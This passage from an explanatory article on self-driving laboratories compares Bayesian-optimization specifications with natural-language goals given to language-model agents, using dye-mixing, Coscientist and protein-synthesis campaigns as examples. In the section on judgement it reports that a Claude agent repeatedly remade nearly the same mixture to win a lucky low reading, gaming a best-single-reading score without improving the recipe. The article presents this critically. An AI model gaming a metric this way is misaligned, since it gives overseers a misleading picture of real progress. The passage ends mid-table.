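# Specifying experiments by parameter space or by natural-language goal in self-driving laboratories

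## What is a self-driving laboratory, and who decides what it tries?

A self-driving laboratory is automated laboratory equipment coupled to software that picks the next experiment from the results of earlier ones. Researchers use such laboratories to look for better catalysts, thin films, nanoparticles, battery materials and proteins. Adesiji, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs*, describe these laboratories as common across materials science and chemistry less than a decade after the first one for materials research appeared. A robot that only works through a chemist's preset list of reactions does not count. According to King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, automation becomes a self-driving laboratory only when choosing experiments and interpreting their results form a closed loop.

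Authors disagree about how autonomous a laboratory must be to count as self-driving. *Perspectives for self-driving labs in synthetic biology* (2022) sets the minimum at level 3 of an autonomy scale, where software closes the loop and interprets routine results but passes anomalies to people. *Benchmarking Autonomy in Scientific Experiments* (2026) reserves the term for level 5, where the system also forms the hypothesis and nobody intervenes. Few existing machines would qualify under that definition. In most of them, King notes, people have largely settled the instruments, materials, objective and permitted actions beforehand. They can do this by writing out variables and numerical limits, or they can state a goal in ordinary language and leave a language model to work out the rest.

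### The loop and the campaign

Chemists usually describe the work as a cycle of designing, making, testing and analysing. Qin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Physical Testbed for Self-Driving Laboratories*, built a deliberately simple version with grocery-store food colouring. The task is to match the colour of a target liquid. The software designs each experiment by proposing volumes of red, yellow and blue dye solution and of water, totalling 250 microlitres. A robot makes the mixture by pipetting the four liquids into one well of a plastic plate. A plate reader tests the mixture by measuring how much light it absorbs at three wavelengths. The software analyses the result, adds it to the record and designs the next mixture.

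A campaign is a series of experiments with one stated aim. According to Adesiji and colleagues, the aim is typically to find the settings that maximize a measurable property. Each of Qin and colleagues' campaigns went through the loop 48 times in about four hours, without anyone touching the equipment.

Many laboratories automate only part of the loop. In *Aptamers as a sandbox for lab-in-the-loop agentic molecular discovery* (2026), AI agents designed each round of candidate aptamers (short strands of genetic material that bind to a chosen target) and analysed the raw counts, while people did the bench work in between. In *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (2026), Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues had chemists prepare a plate of 28 reactions and controls, then let an agent decide which wells to measure, in what order, and how to interpret the spectra.

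The choice of the next experiment matters because nobody can try everything. Even if the dye robot measured out liquid only in steps of 5 microlitres, there would be 23,426 possible mixtures, and making them all at twelve an hour would take about 81 days. Adding a fifth liquid would push the number past 300,000. Adesiji and colleagues reviewed the published benchmarks to see how many experiments a good choice saves. In the median case, a learning algorithm reached a given performance with a sixth as many experiments as a reference strategy, which was most often random selection. The individual figures vary widely, and the most common kind of benchmark replays old data instead of running new experiments.

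### Two kinds of decision-maker

Most self-driving laboratories make this choice with Bayesian optimization, which fits a statistical model to past results and uses its predictions to choose the next experiment. For any untried mixture, this surrogate model predicts the outcome and estimates how uncertain that prediction is. An acquisition function combines the two into a score for how useful it would be to run that mixture next. A mixture can score well because its predicted outcome is good, or because the prediction is so uncertain that the actual outcome might be good. The laboratory runs the mixture with the highest score, updates the model with the result, and scores the untried mixtures again. Qin and colleagues gave their optimizer 12 random mixtures to begin with, and it picked the other 36 one at a time.

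A language-model agent, by contrast, is a language model that can call tools, run code and act on the results over many steps. Qin and colleagues used Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, which received the full list of past mixtures and measurements as text, wrote and ran Python code to look for patterns, and then proposed the next mixture. They hid the subject from it by calling the inputs x and the outputs y, so that it could not use what it had learned about colour in training. In other work, that background knowledge is much of the reason for using a language model.

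For specifying experiments, the main difference between an optimizer and a language model is what each needs to start a campaign. An optimizer cannot propose anything until someone has named the variables, their limits and the quantity to improve, while a language model can start from a goal written in a sentence.

King traces computer control of laboratory instruments by an AI system to Jan Żytkow and colleagues in 1990. He credits the architecture of the self-driving laboratory to Eve, a 2015 drug-screening robot and the successor to Adam, a robot he had worked on. According to *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), the first mature platforms treated discovery as optimization over a parameter space. They searched for materials such as thin films and photocatalysts. In 2023 Coscientist, a system built on the language model GPT-4, planned and carried out chemical experiments. By 2026 agents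 were running long campaigns. OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to a remotely operated laboratory for six rounds of work on cell-free protein synthesis, a way of making proteins without growing cells. Smith, Wong and colleagues, in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, count 29,527 reaction mixtures on 480 plates, while OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) gives more than 36,000 on 580. In both accounts people prepared and loaded reagents, and OpenAI adds that protocol improvements needed human oversight.

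### What a specification contains

A specification is everything that fixes what a campaign may try and what counts as success. The dye campaigns had a short one.

| Part | What it fixes | In the dye campaigns |
|---|---|---|
| Variables | The quantities the campaign may change | Volumes of red, yellow and blue dye and of water |
| Bounds | The lowest and highest value of each | 0 to 250 microlitres |
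| Constraints | Rules that link variables or forbid combinations | The four volumes add up to 250 microlitres |
| Objective | The quantity to maximize, minimize or bring to a target | Smallest distance between measured and target absorbance |
| Budget | How much the campaign may spend | 48 mixtures |
| Stopping rule | When the campaign ends | After the 48th mixture, even if an earlier one matched |

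The variables, bounds and constraints together define the parameter space, or search space, which is the set of all experiments the campaign is allowed to run. One can change the method that searches this space without changing the specification.

Small entries in such a table can have large effects. Qin and colleagues' plate reader measures absorbance at only three wavelengths, so two liquids with different full spectra can give identical readings, and either would count as a match. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) conclude from the laboratories they survey in *Agentic AI for Self-Driving Laboratories in Soft Matter* that the choice of variables, constraints and objective often matters more than small differences between algorithms. The choice of language matters too. King prefers formal languages for science because statements in English can be ambiguous, incomplete or dependent on context,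 as most stated goals are.

### Writing the specification and choosing the experiment

Who writes the specification and who chooses the next experiment within it are separate questions, though discussions of laboratory autonomy often conflate them. A chemist who wants more product from a coupling reaction can write the specification herself. She might set the temperature between 40 and 90 °C, the reaction time between 10 and 120 minutes, and the catalyst between 1 and 5 per cent, with the yield measured by chromatography as the objective, a limit of thirty runs, and an early stop at a yield of 90 per cent. If she gives this specification to a Bayesian optimizer, it returns a temperature, a time and a catalyst loading, then a new set after each run. If she gives the same specification to a language model, the model reads the table of results and might propose a cooler run because the last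 two hot ones gave a by-product.

Now suppose she writes no file and types one sentence: "Get the yield as high as you can without wasting catalyst." A language model must turn that into ranges and decide whether "without wasting" means a 3 per cent cap, a second objective to trade against yield, or almost no constraint. It can write its answers into a file and start a Bayesian optimizer on them. Or it can also choose the experiments itself, in which case there may never be a file, and she could work out the limits only afterwards, from the runs it proposed.

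That makes four combinations, since a person or a language model can write the specification and an optimizer or a language model can choose the experiments. If the chemist picked every run by hand, the laboratory would be automated but not self-driving. Qin and colleagues' experiment covers the two combinations in which a person writes the specification. *La Agente Óptima* (Möller, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which the user states an objective in ordinary language, an agent writes the campaign as a program, and Bayesian optimization normally picks the experiments. Liu and colleagues come close to giving a language model both jobs. Their agent drafts the limits from an expert's requirements and later chooses the measurements, but the expert must first approve the limits.

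In real campaigns, people and models can also share the work of specifying experiments. Smith and colleagues set the goal of minimizing the cost per gram of a fluorescent test protein and wrote a schema, a machine-checkable description of the fields and values that a request must have. GPT-5 then designed the plates. In its notebook entries it kept suggesting reagents that were not on the permitted list, so the staff asked it to rank its suggestions, bought those that were commercially available and added them to the list. This expanded the parameter space during the campaign.

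Scales of autonomy hide these differences. At level 3 of King's scale, people specify the objective, the available actions and the boundaries, and software chooses within them. At level 4, people supply only high-level goals, resources, ethical limits and review points. Qin and colleagues' optimizer and their agent are at the same level, although they pick mixtures in different ways. Möller and colleagues' system is hard to place because a language model does much of the writing and a conventional algorithm does most of the choosing.

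### Explicitness, reviewability and predictability

Giving a language model either job can change how much a person knows about a campaign before it runs. Explicitness is how much of the specification someone has written down before the campaign starts. Reviewability is how easily a person can check the specification and the proposed experiments before they run. Predictability is how well a person can tell beforehand which experiments the system will or will not attempt.

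Reviewability is different from good record-keeping. Chen and colleagues ask for what they call verifiability, meaning that proposed actions rest on structured specifications, run through tools and leave a record that others can audit and repeat. Möller and colleagues' system stores the score of each experiment the optimizer suggests, along with the model's prediction and uncertainty. Such a record helps a chemist who wants to know why a run happened, but it helps less if the chemist would have stopped the run. Stopping a run can matter because, as King points out, a wrong command to a physical laboratory can damage equipment, waste scarce materials or create a hazard.

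A specification can be completely explicit and still be too long for a person to review. Suppose the chemist with the coupling reaction adds a choice of 40 solvents and 60 ligands, with a table that marks which pairs are safe to combine. Hardly anyone will read all 2,400 entries. The same thing happens with proposed experiments. Each plate in Smith and colleagues' campaign existed beforehand as a file listing every mixture, but a reviewer who spent one minute on each of the 29,527 mixtures would have needed about twelve working weeks. Software did the checking instead. It confirmed such things as plate layout, controls and volumes, a narrower check than a biochemist would make when reading a recipe.

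How predictable a system is depends on its bounds and on the chooser. If something enforces the bounds, we can predict what the system will not try, even when nobody has written a specification. A robot with four bottles on its deck can mix only those four liquids, whatever its prose goal. Predicting what it will try depends on the chooser. Nobody can name an optimizer's thirtieth mixture in advance, because it depends on the previous 29 measurements, but the rule that picks it stays the same throughout. Qin and colleagues' agent began all three of its campaigns by trying equal volumes of the four liquids and then each liquid alone. After that it moved between several kinds of fitted curve, sometimes giving recent results more weight or checking for instrument drift, in a sequence its instructions did not specify.

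Liu and colleagues' work shows that a system can check every step an agent takes and still be unpredictable. Software compared each of the agent's requests with the approved limits, the list of permitted methods and the state of the instrument. It refused or deferred 12 requests in a campaign of 465 tool calls, and the agent never exceeded its measurement budget. Liu and colleagues then replayed the stored data under different budgets. With a tight budget, the agent chose the wells it expected to be informative and typically reached the best one at about its seventh measurement. With a budget large enough for all 28 wells, it worked through the plate in order and reached the best one at the 21st. They ran the full budget only once, so the difference may not be repeatable. But both orders were within the limits, and a reviewer who had read and approved those limits would not have known which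 order to expect.

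## What does a scientist write down for a Bayesian-optimization campaign?

A Bayesian optimizer works only with numbers, so the scientist has to turn the aim of the campaign into a mathematical problem before the first run. Wakabayashi and Otsuka (2026), in *Bayesian Optimization for Self-Driving Materials Laboratories*, write the general problem as

$$x^* = \underset{x \in X}{\operatorname{argmax}}\; f(x)$$

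The symbol $x$ stands for the settings of one experiment, such as a temperature, a pressure and an annealing time. $X$ is the parameter space. The objective $f(x)$ is the true value of the quantity of interest at those settings, and $x^*$ is the combination where that value is highest. Nobody has a formula for $f$, so the laboratory can learn about it only by running experiments, and every result contains some error:

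$$y_i = f(x_i) + \varepsilon_i$$

The noise $\varepsilon_i$ includes instrument error, differences between samples made from the same recipe, and errors from the software that turns raw data into a score. The simplest assumption is that the noise follows a normal distribution with the same variance across the parameter space.

The scientist also has to choose a budget, a stopping rule and a starting design, which is the set of experiments the laboratory runs before the model has any data. A campaign can stop when results no longer improve, when a result reaches a chosen value, or when the budget runs out.

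### The dye problem in numbers

Qin and colleagues' dye-mixing task is small enough to write out completely. Let $x_1$ to $x_4$ be the volumes of red, yellow and blue dye and of water, in microlitres. Let $S(x)$ be the three absorbances that the plate reader measures for that mixture, at 400, 600 and 700 nanometres, and let $t$ be the three target absorbances. The problem is then

$$\min_x \lVert S(x) - t \rVert \quad \text{subject to} \quad x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + x_4 = 250, \quad x_i \ge 0$$

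The double bars mean ordinary straight-line distance. Suppose the target is 0.80, 0.30 and 0.10, and a mixture measures 0.83, 0.34 and 0.10. The differences are 0.03, 0.04 and 0, so the distance is $\sqrt{0.03^2 + 0.04^2} = 0.05$. Minimizing this distance is the same as maximizing its negative, which puts the problem in the general form.

Only three of the four volumes can be chosen freely, because they must add up to 250. Qin and colleagues therefore gave the optimizer the three dye volumes, required that their sum not exceed 250, and filled the rest of the well with water. For the targets, they made and measured three random mixtures, so each target could be reached with the liquids on the robot's deck. Scientists in a real campaign usually have no such guarantee. At the end of one campaign, Möller and colleagues' system concluded that the available reagents probably could not reach its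 target.

They also took their rule for when a mixture matched from the manufacturer's accuracy specification for the plate reader. At 400 nanometres, for absorbances up to 2, a reading may be off by up to 1.5 per cent plus 0.010. For a reading of about 0.80 that allows an error of 0.022, so the mixture in the example, which is off by 0.03, does not match.

### Predicting the untried mixtures

The surrogate model is usually a Gaussian process. It rests on the assumption that similar settings give similar results, and it uses a formula, the kernel, to express how similar two settings are. Qin and colleagues used the radial-basis-function kernel, which for one variable is

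$$k(x, x') = \sigma_f^2 \exp\left(-\frac{(x - x')^2}{2l^2}\right)$$

Here $\sigma_f^2$ sets how much the results vary overall. The length scale $l$ sets how far apart two settings can be before a result at one is little use for predicting the other. If the length scale for yellow dye is 50 microlitres, the results for two mixtures that differ only by 50 microlitres of yellow have a correlation of 0.61. At a difference of 150 microlitres, the correlation falls to 0.01. The software normally estimates the length scale from the data.

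A measurement mainly changes the model's predictions for similar mixtures. Suppose the model starts with a prediction of 0.80 for every mixture, with a standard deviation of 0.40, and the laboratory measures an absorbance of 1.20 at 100 microlitres of yellow. Leaving noise aside, the prediction at 150 microlitres rises to 1.04 and its standard deviation falls to 0.32. At 250 microlitres the prediction stays at about 0.80 and the standard deviation at about 0.40, because that mixture is too far from the measured one. After more measurements, the model still has a predicted mean $\mu(x)$ and a standard deviation $\sigma(x)$ for every mixture in the parameter space, and the standard deviation is small only near mixtures the robot has already made.

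### Scoring them by expected improvement

The acquisition function turns these two numbers into one score. Wakabayashi and Otsuka describe expected improvement as the standard starting point. For any untried experiment, it is the average amount by which the result would beat the best one so far, counting any result that fails to beat it as zero. With a bell-curve prediction, this average has an exact formula:

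$$EI(x) = (\mu(x) - y_{best})\,\Phi(z) + \sigma(x)\,\varphi(z), \qquad z = \frac{\mu(x) - y_{best}}{\sigma(x)}$$

$\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$, and $\varphi(z)$ is the height of the bell curve at $z$. The first term grows with the predicted gain and the second with the uncertainty.

Suppose the best mixture so far has an error of 0.050. The model predicts an error of 0.045 for mixture A, with a standard deviation of 0.005, and 0.080 for mixture B, with a standard deviation of 0.050. A has an 84 per cent chance of setting a new best, compared with 27 per cent for B, but B could improve the result much more. Expected improvement is 0.0054 for A and 0.0084 for B, so the robot makes B. With probability of improvement, another acquisition function that ignores the size of the gain, the robot would have made A.

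The example has a small flaw that Wakabayashi and Otsuka warn about. An error can't be negative, but the bell curve for mixture B gives about a 5 per cent chance that it is. Qin and colleagues avoided this by fitting a separate Gaussian process to the absorbance at each of three wavelengths and calculating the error from the predictions. The exact formula for expected improvement doesn't apply to an error calculated this way, so the software estimates it using random draws from the three models.

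### One round of the loop

In Qin and colleagues' campaigns, the 12 random mixtures were the starting design. Each of the 36 rounds after them went as follows.

1. The software fits the three models to the volumes and absorbances of all the mixtures so far.
2. It searches the permitted dye volumes for the highest expected improvement. It starts from 512 random candidates and refines the search from 32 starting points.
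3. It sets the water volume to whatever remains of the 250 microlitres.
4. The robot makes the mixture, the plate reader measures it, and the software adds the result to the record.

The computing took about 16 seconds per round, while the robot and plate reader took about four and a half minutes.

### What a reviewer can read off

The four volumes and their fixed sum define a tetrahedron. Each corner is a well filled with a single liquid (red, yellow, blue or water), and every permitted mixture lies inside the tetrahedron or on its surface. The specification sets no smallest step, so the optimizer could select 41.7 microlitres of blue. If a reviewer rounds the volumes to the nearest 10 microlitres, there are 3,276 possible mixtures, the number of ways to share 25 portions among four liquids. The campaign would make at most 48 of them, or about 1.5 per cent.

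A reviewer who knows nothing about Gaussian processes can also work out that no well will receive more than 250 microlitres and that the campaign cannot use more than 12 millilitres of any one liquid, even if it makes the same pure dye 48 times. These limits matter little for food colouring, but with a toxic or expensive reagent, a safety officer could use the same calculation to find how much could be in use at once and how much to order.

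Checking the corners is enough only when the hazard is greatest there. Two reagents that are harmless alone may react when mixed, so the dangerous settings are in the middle of the parameter space. The scientist then has to know about the reaction and write a constraint that excludes those settings. Wakabayashi and Otsuka recommend removing known dangers of this kind from the parameter space before the optimizer scores anything.

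### The optimizer against the agent

Qin and colleagues ran both the Bayesian optimizer and the Claude Opus 5 agent once on each of the three targets. The error in this table is the root-mean-square difference, in absorbance units, between the campaign's best mixture and the target across the three wavelengths.

| Target | Mixtures until a match, optimizer | Mixtures until a match, agent | Best error, optimizer | Best error, agent |
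|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | 10 | 0.0055 | 0.0030 |
| 2 | 34 | 23 | 0.0040 | 0.0081 |
| 3 | No match in 48 | 11 | 0.0292 | 0.0100 |

The agent matched all three targets and needed fewer mixtures each time. Both methods worked from the same written specification, so the comparison tests how well they choose experiments and gives no evidence about how well a language model would specify them.

Some of the agent's lead may come from the starting design. The optimizer tested 12 random mixtures before its models chose any. The agent chose to start with five, and on targets 1 and 3 it found a match before the optimizer would have made its first model-based choice. The agent was 11 mixtures ahead on both target 1 and target 2, while the optimizer's starting design was seven mixtures longer, so a shorter or more regular start might have narrowed the gap. The starting design is a less convincing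 explanation for target 3, where the optimizer settled on nearly identical red mixtures and never reached the target.

On target 2 the agent found a match sooner, but the optimizer finished with about half the agent's error. With a single run per target, nobody can tell how much of the difference is luck, since another 12 random mixtures would have given the optimizer a different start. *Synergizing chemical and AI communities for advancing laboratories of the future* (2025) describes a more thorough comparison, in which 50 expert chemists played the same reaction-optimization game as an optimizer named EDBO, which played it 50 times. According to Wakabayashi and Otsuka, EDBO was more consistent than the chemists and needed fewer experiments on average. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that a more confident conclusion may need further experiments.

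The agent saved some human work because it needed neither the custom code nor the hand-chosen settings that Qin and colleagues prepared for the Bayesian optimizer. It had access to a Bayesian-optimization library but never used it. It took about 19 seconds to propose a mixture, and the three campaigns cost $20.83 in language-model fees.

### What the written problem leaves to judgement

An optimizer improves only the number it receives, as Wakabayashi and Otsuka point out. Often that number is a proxy, such as a quick X-ray or optical measurement used in place of a finished device's performance, and the sample with the best X-ray result may not make the best device. The dye campaigns had the same problem. On target 2, the optimizer and the agent both matched the three absorbances, but their final liquids were visibly different colours, so at least one of them would have failed if the aim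 had been a liquid that looked like the target.

Scoring a campaign by its best single reading also rewards lucky measurements. Once the agent had concluded that the remaining error was mostly noise, it kept making nearly the same mixture to get a favourable reading by chance. This lowers the best recorded error without improving the recipe. Repeats can be useful, for example to estimate the noise or confirm a result, but the scientist then has to score their average.

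Bounds can also be too tight. If the best settings lie outside the bounds, the optimizer cannot find them, however long the campaign runs. *Bayesian Optimization for Hyperparameters Tuning in Neural Networks* (2024) describes a computing example in which the optimizer chose the same point about 30 times from the 22nd trial on, at 25 minutes a trial. The settings had to be whole numbers, and each new proposal rounded to the point just tried. The researchers suspected that the bounds were too small and doubled one from 8 to 16 for the next experiments. In a laboratory, proposals that pile up at the edge of the parameter space may mean that the best settings lie beyond it, but optimizers also tend to favour the edges because the model is less certain there.

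A scientist has to decide how to turn named options, such as solvents, into numbers. *Synergizing chemical and AI communities for advancing laboratories of the future* gives an example with 6 azadicarboxylates, 12 phosphines, 5 amounts of each of these reagents, 5 solvents, 4 concentrations and 5 temperatures, which makes 180,000 combinations. A chemist can check that list in a minute, but it doesn't specify how similar two solvents are. The common method, one-hot encoding, gives each solvent its own column of zeros and ones, which makes every pair equally different. Wakabayashi and Otsuka point out that this encoding cannot represent the fact that methanol and ethanol may behave much alike while water behaves very differently. Two chemists who encode the solvents differently could therefore get different experiments from the same list and the same results. Units can have a similar effect.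 A pressure of up to a million pascals dominates a mole fraction between 0.1 and 0.2 unless someone rescales them.

Adding knowledge does not always help. Weichert, Ernis and colleagues (2025), in *When Less is More*, used Bayesian optimization to design a plastic from new polypropylene, recycled plastic, a filler and an additive that makes it tougher. As in the dye problem, the proportions had to add up to a fixed total, and engineers limited the filler to 30 per cent and the additive to 20 per cent. They wanted a melt flow rate (how easily the molten plastic flows) close to 10 grams per 10 minutes, along with minimum values for stiffness and impact strength. They had tried 25 recipes by hand, and two met both minimums.

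Weichert and colleagues added information from the materials' data sheets, which turned the four proportions they were varying into eleven variables. They also multiplied each recipe's expected improvement by the probability that it would meet both minimums, a common way to handle limits that are unknown beforehand. No earlier experiment had met both minimums, and the optimizer could not find a recipe for which both probabilities were above zero, so it had no basis for choosing one. Relaxing the minimums and then changing the objective each gave only one recipe with enough impact strength. When they went back to the four proportions, 10 recipes met the minimums.

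This comparison has weaknesses. Weichert and colleagues scored the optimizer's recipes with a statistical model of earlier measurements, without making any new plastic, and they rebuilt the model before the successful attempt. The optimizer's best melt flow rate was 6.13, slightly further from the target than the engineers' 6.65.

The scientist also needs a rule for failed experiments, because if the software discards them, the optimizer may propose similar settings again. Wakabayashi and Otsuka describe a method they call floor padding, which gives a failed run the worst valid score so far. They had used it to grow films of the magnetic oxide strontium ruthenate, and in 35 runs reached record electrical quality for films under the same kind of strain. But floor padding suits only runs in which the material itself failed. If the instrument broke down, the low score could mark a good recipe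 as bad, so the scientist should measure the sample again instead.

The surrogate and the acquisition function have their own settings, which can change the outcome even when the written problem stays the same. Yoon and Li (2026), in *STaSBO*, ran 30 combinations of them on six mathematical test problems. The best combination for one five-variable problem ranked between 22nd and 27th on the other five problems, while another combination never ranked lower than tenth. In *Benchmarking the Performance of Bayesian Optimization across Multiple Experimental Materials Science Domains*, which uses five sets of real laboratory data, a Gaussian process with a separate length scale for each variable did better than the commonly used version with a single one. Qin and colleagues kept the default kernel and noise model, so their result for target 3 may reflect those settings as much as Bayesian optimization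 itself.

### The expertise it takes

A chemist who wants to adopt the method therefore has a lot to learn. *Bayesian optimization for chemical reactions*, a 2026 review written for chemists, covers kernel design, ways to represent categorical variables, and strategies for handling several objectives and batches of experiments. According to *Efficient and Principled Scientific Discovery through Bayesian Optimization* (2026), many real problems need reshaping before existing tools can handle them, which takes a background in machine learning or optimization that many experimental scientists lack.

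Several groups report that this keeps scientists away from the method. Möller and colleagues write that connecting an optimizer to the equipment, maintaining the campaign and interpreting its decisions typically require programming and optimization skills that domain scientists may not have. Baird, Falkowski and Sparks (2025) write in *Honegumi* that optimization libraries are rarely designed for experimental research, so their tutorials are of limited use to experimentalists. Peter Frazier, an early proponent of the method for materials design, named other barriers in a 2022 conference talk. He said that developing a drug or a material involves many stages and goals, which do not fit into a single optimization problem, and that a few poor suggestions can destroy an experimentalist's trust.

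Most of these accounts come from people introducing a tool or tutorial to solve the problem, and they do not show how many scientists have tried the method and given up. Weichert and colleagues' experience is more concrete. Several of them worked at an AI research institute and they used a standard library, but they still needed four attempts to find a version of the problem that worked.

Newer tools handle much of the programming. Honegumi's users pick options from a grid and receive a working Python script. *BASIL* (2026) describes a program in which a scientist enters the name, type and bounds of each variable in a form, types in the results, and presses a button to get the next experiment. A chemist using it would not have to write code, but she would still have to decide whether 90 °C is the right upper limit, whether the measured yield is what she really wants, and which variables to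 leave out.

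## How does a language model turn a sentence into experiments?

A language-model agent can take over several decisions that a Bayesian optimizer leaves to the chemist, such as which variables to change and how far. An early example is Coscientist, the GPT-4 system that Boiko, MacKnight and colleagues (2023) describe in *Autonomous chemical research with large language models*. In one of their simplest tests, they described the equipment and asked the system to colour every other row of a 96-well plate in a colour of its choice, using at least 10 microlitres of liquid so the result would be visible. GPT-4 wrote a Python program, and a pipetting robot ran it. The request left open the colour, the starting row and the exact volume, so the model had to choose them.

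### From a sentence to a robot command

The main part of Coscientist is a GPT-4 session named the Planner, which receives the user's request as plain text and can issue four commands. GOOGLE passes a question to another language model, which searches the web and returns an answer. DOCUMENTATION finds the relevant pages in the manual of a robot or a remote laboratory. PYTHON runs calculations in an isolated container, so a faulty program cannot harm the user's computer. EXPERIMENT sends finished code to the laboratory equipment, or gives a person a procedure to follow by hand.

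In Boiko and colleagues' main chemical test, Coscientist had to design and carry out two palladium-catalysed reactions, a Suzuki coupling and a Sonogashira coupling, using the materials on one of the robot's plates. Both reactions attach a new group to an aryl halide, here a benzene ring carrying iodine, bromine or chlorine. The new group comes from a boronic acid in the Suzuki coupling and from an alkyne in the Sonogashira coupling. The plate held a boronic acid, an alkyne, four aryl halides, two catalysts, two bases and a solvent. A second plate, where the reactions would run, sat on a module that heats and shakes it.

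The language model began by searching the web for the two reactions, their proportions and their usual conditions. About half of the pages it retrieved were from Wikipedia. It then chose the ingredients. In repeated runs it never picked the boronic acid for the Sonogashira coupling, but its other choices varied. Four halides, two catalysts and two bases allow 16 combinations for each reaction, not counting the choices of amounts, temperature and time.

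Coscientist then calculated the volumes and wrote a Python program for the robot. The program used the wrong name for a function of the heating module, which was newer than GPT-4's training data. Coscientist looked up the function in the manual, and the corrected program ran. Chemical analysis showed that both products had formed. People carried the plates between instruments but made none of the decisions. The test was whether Coscientist could make the right products, so it gives little evidence of how good the chosen conditions were.

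Other agents go through much the same stages, though some skip one or hand it to ordinary software.

| Stage | What the model produces | What a person could inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Interpreting the request | Text, such as a plan or a restatement of the goal | Only as much as the model writes down |
| Looking things up | Search queries and the pages they return | The log of queries and pages |
| Choosing variables and ranges | In some systems a file, in others only values inside a program | The file, if there is one |
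| Writing the procedure | A program or a laboratory protocol | All of it, if the reader knows the programming language |
| Submitting it | A structured request or a call to the equipment's software | The exact request, if the system waits before sending it |
| Reading the result | Text or code that interprets the data | The data and the interpretation, after the run |
| Replanning | A new plan, program or request | The new version, if the system waits before the next run |

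Choosing variables and ranges is the stage most likely to go undocumented. A program that heats a plate to 75 °C gives only that temperature, not a range, so a chemist who reads it can object to 75 °C but can't tell whether the next program might use 120 °C.

The equipment's software may also fill in settings. Boiko and colleagues had Coscientist write a request to Emerald Cloud Lab, a company that runs experiments for remote customers, to analyse a caffeine sample by chromatography. The company's software chose the column, the solvents and how their proportions changed during the run. The request ran successfully, but an air bubble entered the instrument with the sample. A reviewer who read the request would not have seen these settings or any sign of the bubble.

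### How much the model specifies

Systems differ in how many of these stages they leave to a language model. *Bayesian Optimization of Catalysis with In-Context Learning* (Ramos, Michtavy and colleagues, 2026) uses the model mainly to predict results. Coscientist left nearly everything to the model except the choice of what was on the plate. Smith and colleagues' protein campaign, which used GPT-5, and Möller and colleagues' agent, La Agente Óptima, fall in between.

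| System | Who sets the variables and limits | Who sets the objective | What picks the next experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ramos and colleagues' method | People, as a list of written procedures | People | A formula applied to the model's predictions |
| GPT-5 in Ginkgo's laboratory | People, as a reagent list and a schema | People | The model |
| La Agente Óptima | The model, from the user's request and files | The model, from the user's request | Usually a Bayesian optimizer |
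| Coscientist, in the coupling test | The model, within the materials on the plate | People, as a goal in prose | The model |

### Predicting results from written procedures

To search for catalysts that turn carbon dioxide and hydrogen into carbon monoxide, Ramos and colleagues kept the structure of Bayesian optimization but replaced the Gaussian process with a general-purpose language model such as GPT-4o. They first chose which catalysts and conditions to allow, then converted each combination from a table row into a written procedure for making and testing the catalyst. This produced a pool of 3,720 procedures and later another of 360,000.

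Each round then went as follows.

1. The software shows the model some past experiments with results close to the best so far. The model writes an imaginary procedure that should do better, typically by about 20 per cent.
2. The software searches the pool for procedures whose text resembles the imaginary one, leaving out near-duplicates.
3. For each procedure it finds, the software shows the model the five most similar past experiments and their results, and asks what yield to expect.
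4. The software collects several answers, weights each by the probability the model assigned to it, and calculates a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$.
5. An acquisition function picks one procedure, the laboratory carries it out, and the result joins the record.

One of the acquisition functions was the upper confidence bound, $\mu(x) + \lambda\sigma(x)$, where $\lambda$ sets how much uncertainty raises a candidate's score. Suppose the model predicts yields of 12, 15 and 18 per cent for one catalyst, with weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. The mean is 15.3 and the standard deviation is 2.6. Ramos and colleagues found that the raw standard deviations understated the model's errors, so they multiplied them by 5, giving 12.9 here. With $\lambda$ at 0.5, the catalyst scores 21.7. A second catalyst with a mean of 18 and an adjusted standard deviation of 4 scores 20, so the laboratory would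 make the first one, despite its lower expected yield. The factor of 5 came from data on a different reaction, and Ramos and colleagues warn that it may not suit other tasks.

The imaginary procedure in step 1 may be impossible to carry out, but this does no harm in the laboratory because the software uses it only as a search term, and every experiment that runs comes from a pool that people have defined. The procedure can still waste effort by steering the search to a poor part of the pool. A chemist can review the pool by checking the much shorter lists of metals, supports and conditions used to build it. Ramos and colleagues say that safety depends on how people build the pool, and they recommend compatibility checks and expert review for unfamiliar chemistry.

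In the smaller pool, where every catalyst contained platinum, two campaigns reached yields above 20 per cent within six experiments, which the measurements could not distinguish from the thermodynamic limit. For the larger pool, Ramos and colleagues left out iron, copper, nickel and cobalt, which chemists know to be active. Each catalyst took days to make, so they stopped after ten experiments. Their best two catalysts gave yields of 18.0 and 17.2 per cent, compared with a thermodynamic limit of about 23 per cent. The two campaigns on this pool used different versions of GPT-4 and arrived at the same metals in the same ratio. That could mean both found the best part of the pool, or that training had given the two models similar biases.

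A language model's advantage over a Gaussian process seems to be mainly convenience. Ramos and colleagues also searched about 12,800 published procedures for converting methane into heavier hydrocarbons. GPT-4o and a Gaussian process that used numerical versions of the same texts both reached the top 1 per cent after ten experiments, on average. The language model needed no kernel, but its predictions vary from run to run, unlike those of a Gaussian process. When Ramos and colleagues replaced the real results with random ones, their method did no better than random selection. This suggests that it had been learning from the results, not relying only on GPT-4o's prior knowledge of methane chemistry.

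### Choosing mixtures from a permitted list

A language model can also pick the experiments directly while people control what it may vary. Boiko and colleagues tested this as a game, using two published datasets that give the yield for every combination of reaction conditions. In each of 20 turns, the model chose a combination, explained its choice and received the yield. The only firm rule was that it had to state its choice in JSON, a format that software can read. GPT-3.5 often broke this rule, so it produced few usable results. GPT-4 found better conditions on the Suzuki dataset than a standard Bayesian optimizer did. Boiko and colleagues could not rule out that GPT-4 had seen the datasets in training, though they would have expected better first guesses if it had.

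Smith and colleagues gave GPT-5 a similar job in Ginkgo's remotely operated laboratory, to make the fluorescent protein cheaply. The list of permitted reagents included each one's concentration, composition and price. Each plate had room for four copies each of 78 different mixtures, plus standards and controls. Each well held 20 microlitres, including 5 of cell lysate (the protein-making contents of broken-open bacteria), 2 of DNA and 2 of a basic buffer. The model could fill the other 11 microlitres with reagents from the list.

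The campaign took six months, and the model received more information as it went on.

| Round | Plates | Different mixtures | What the model had for the first time |
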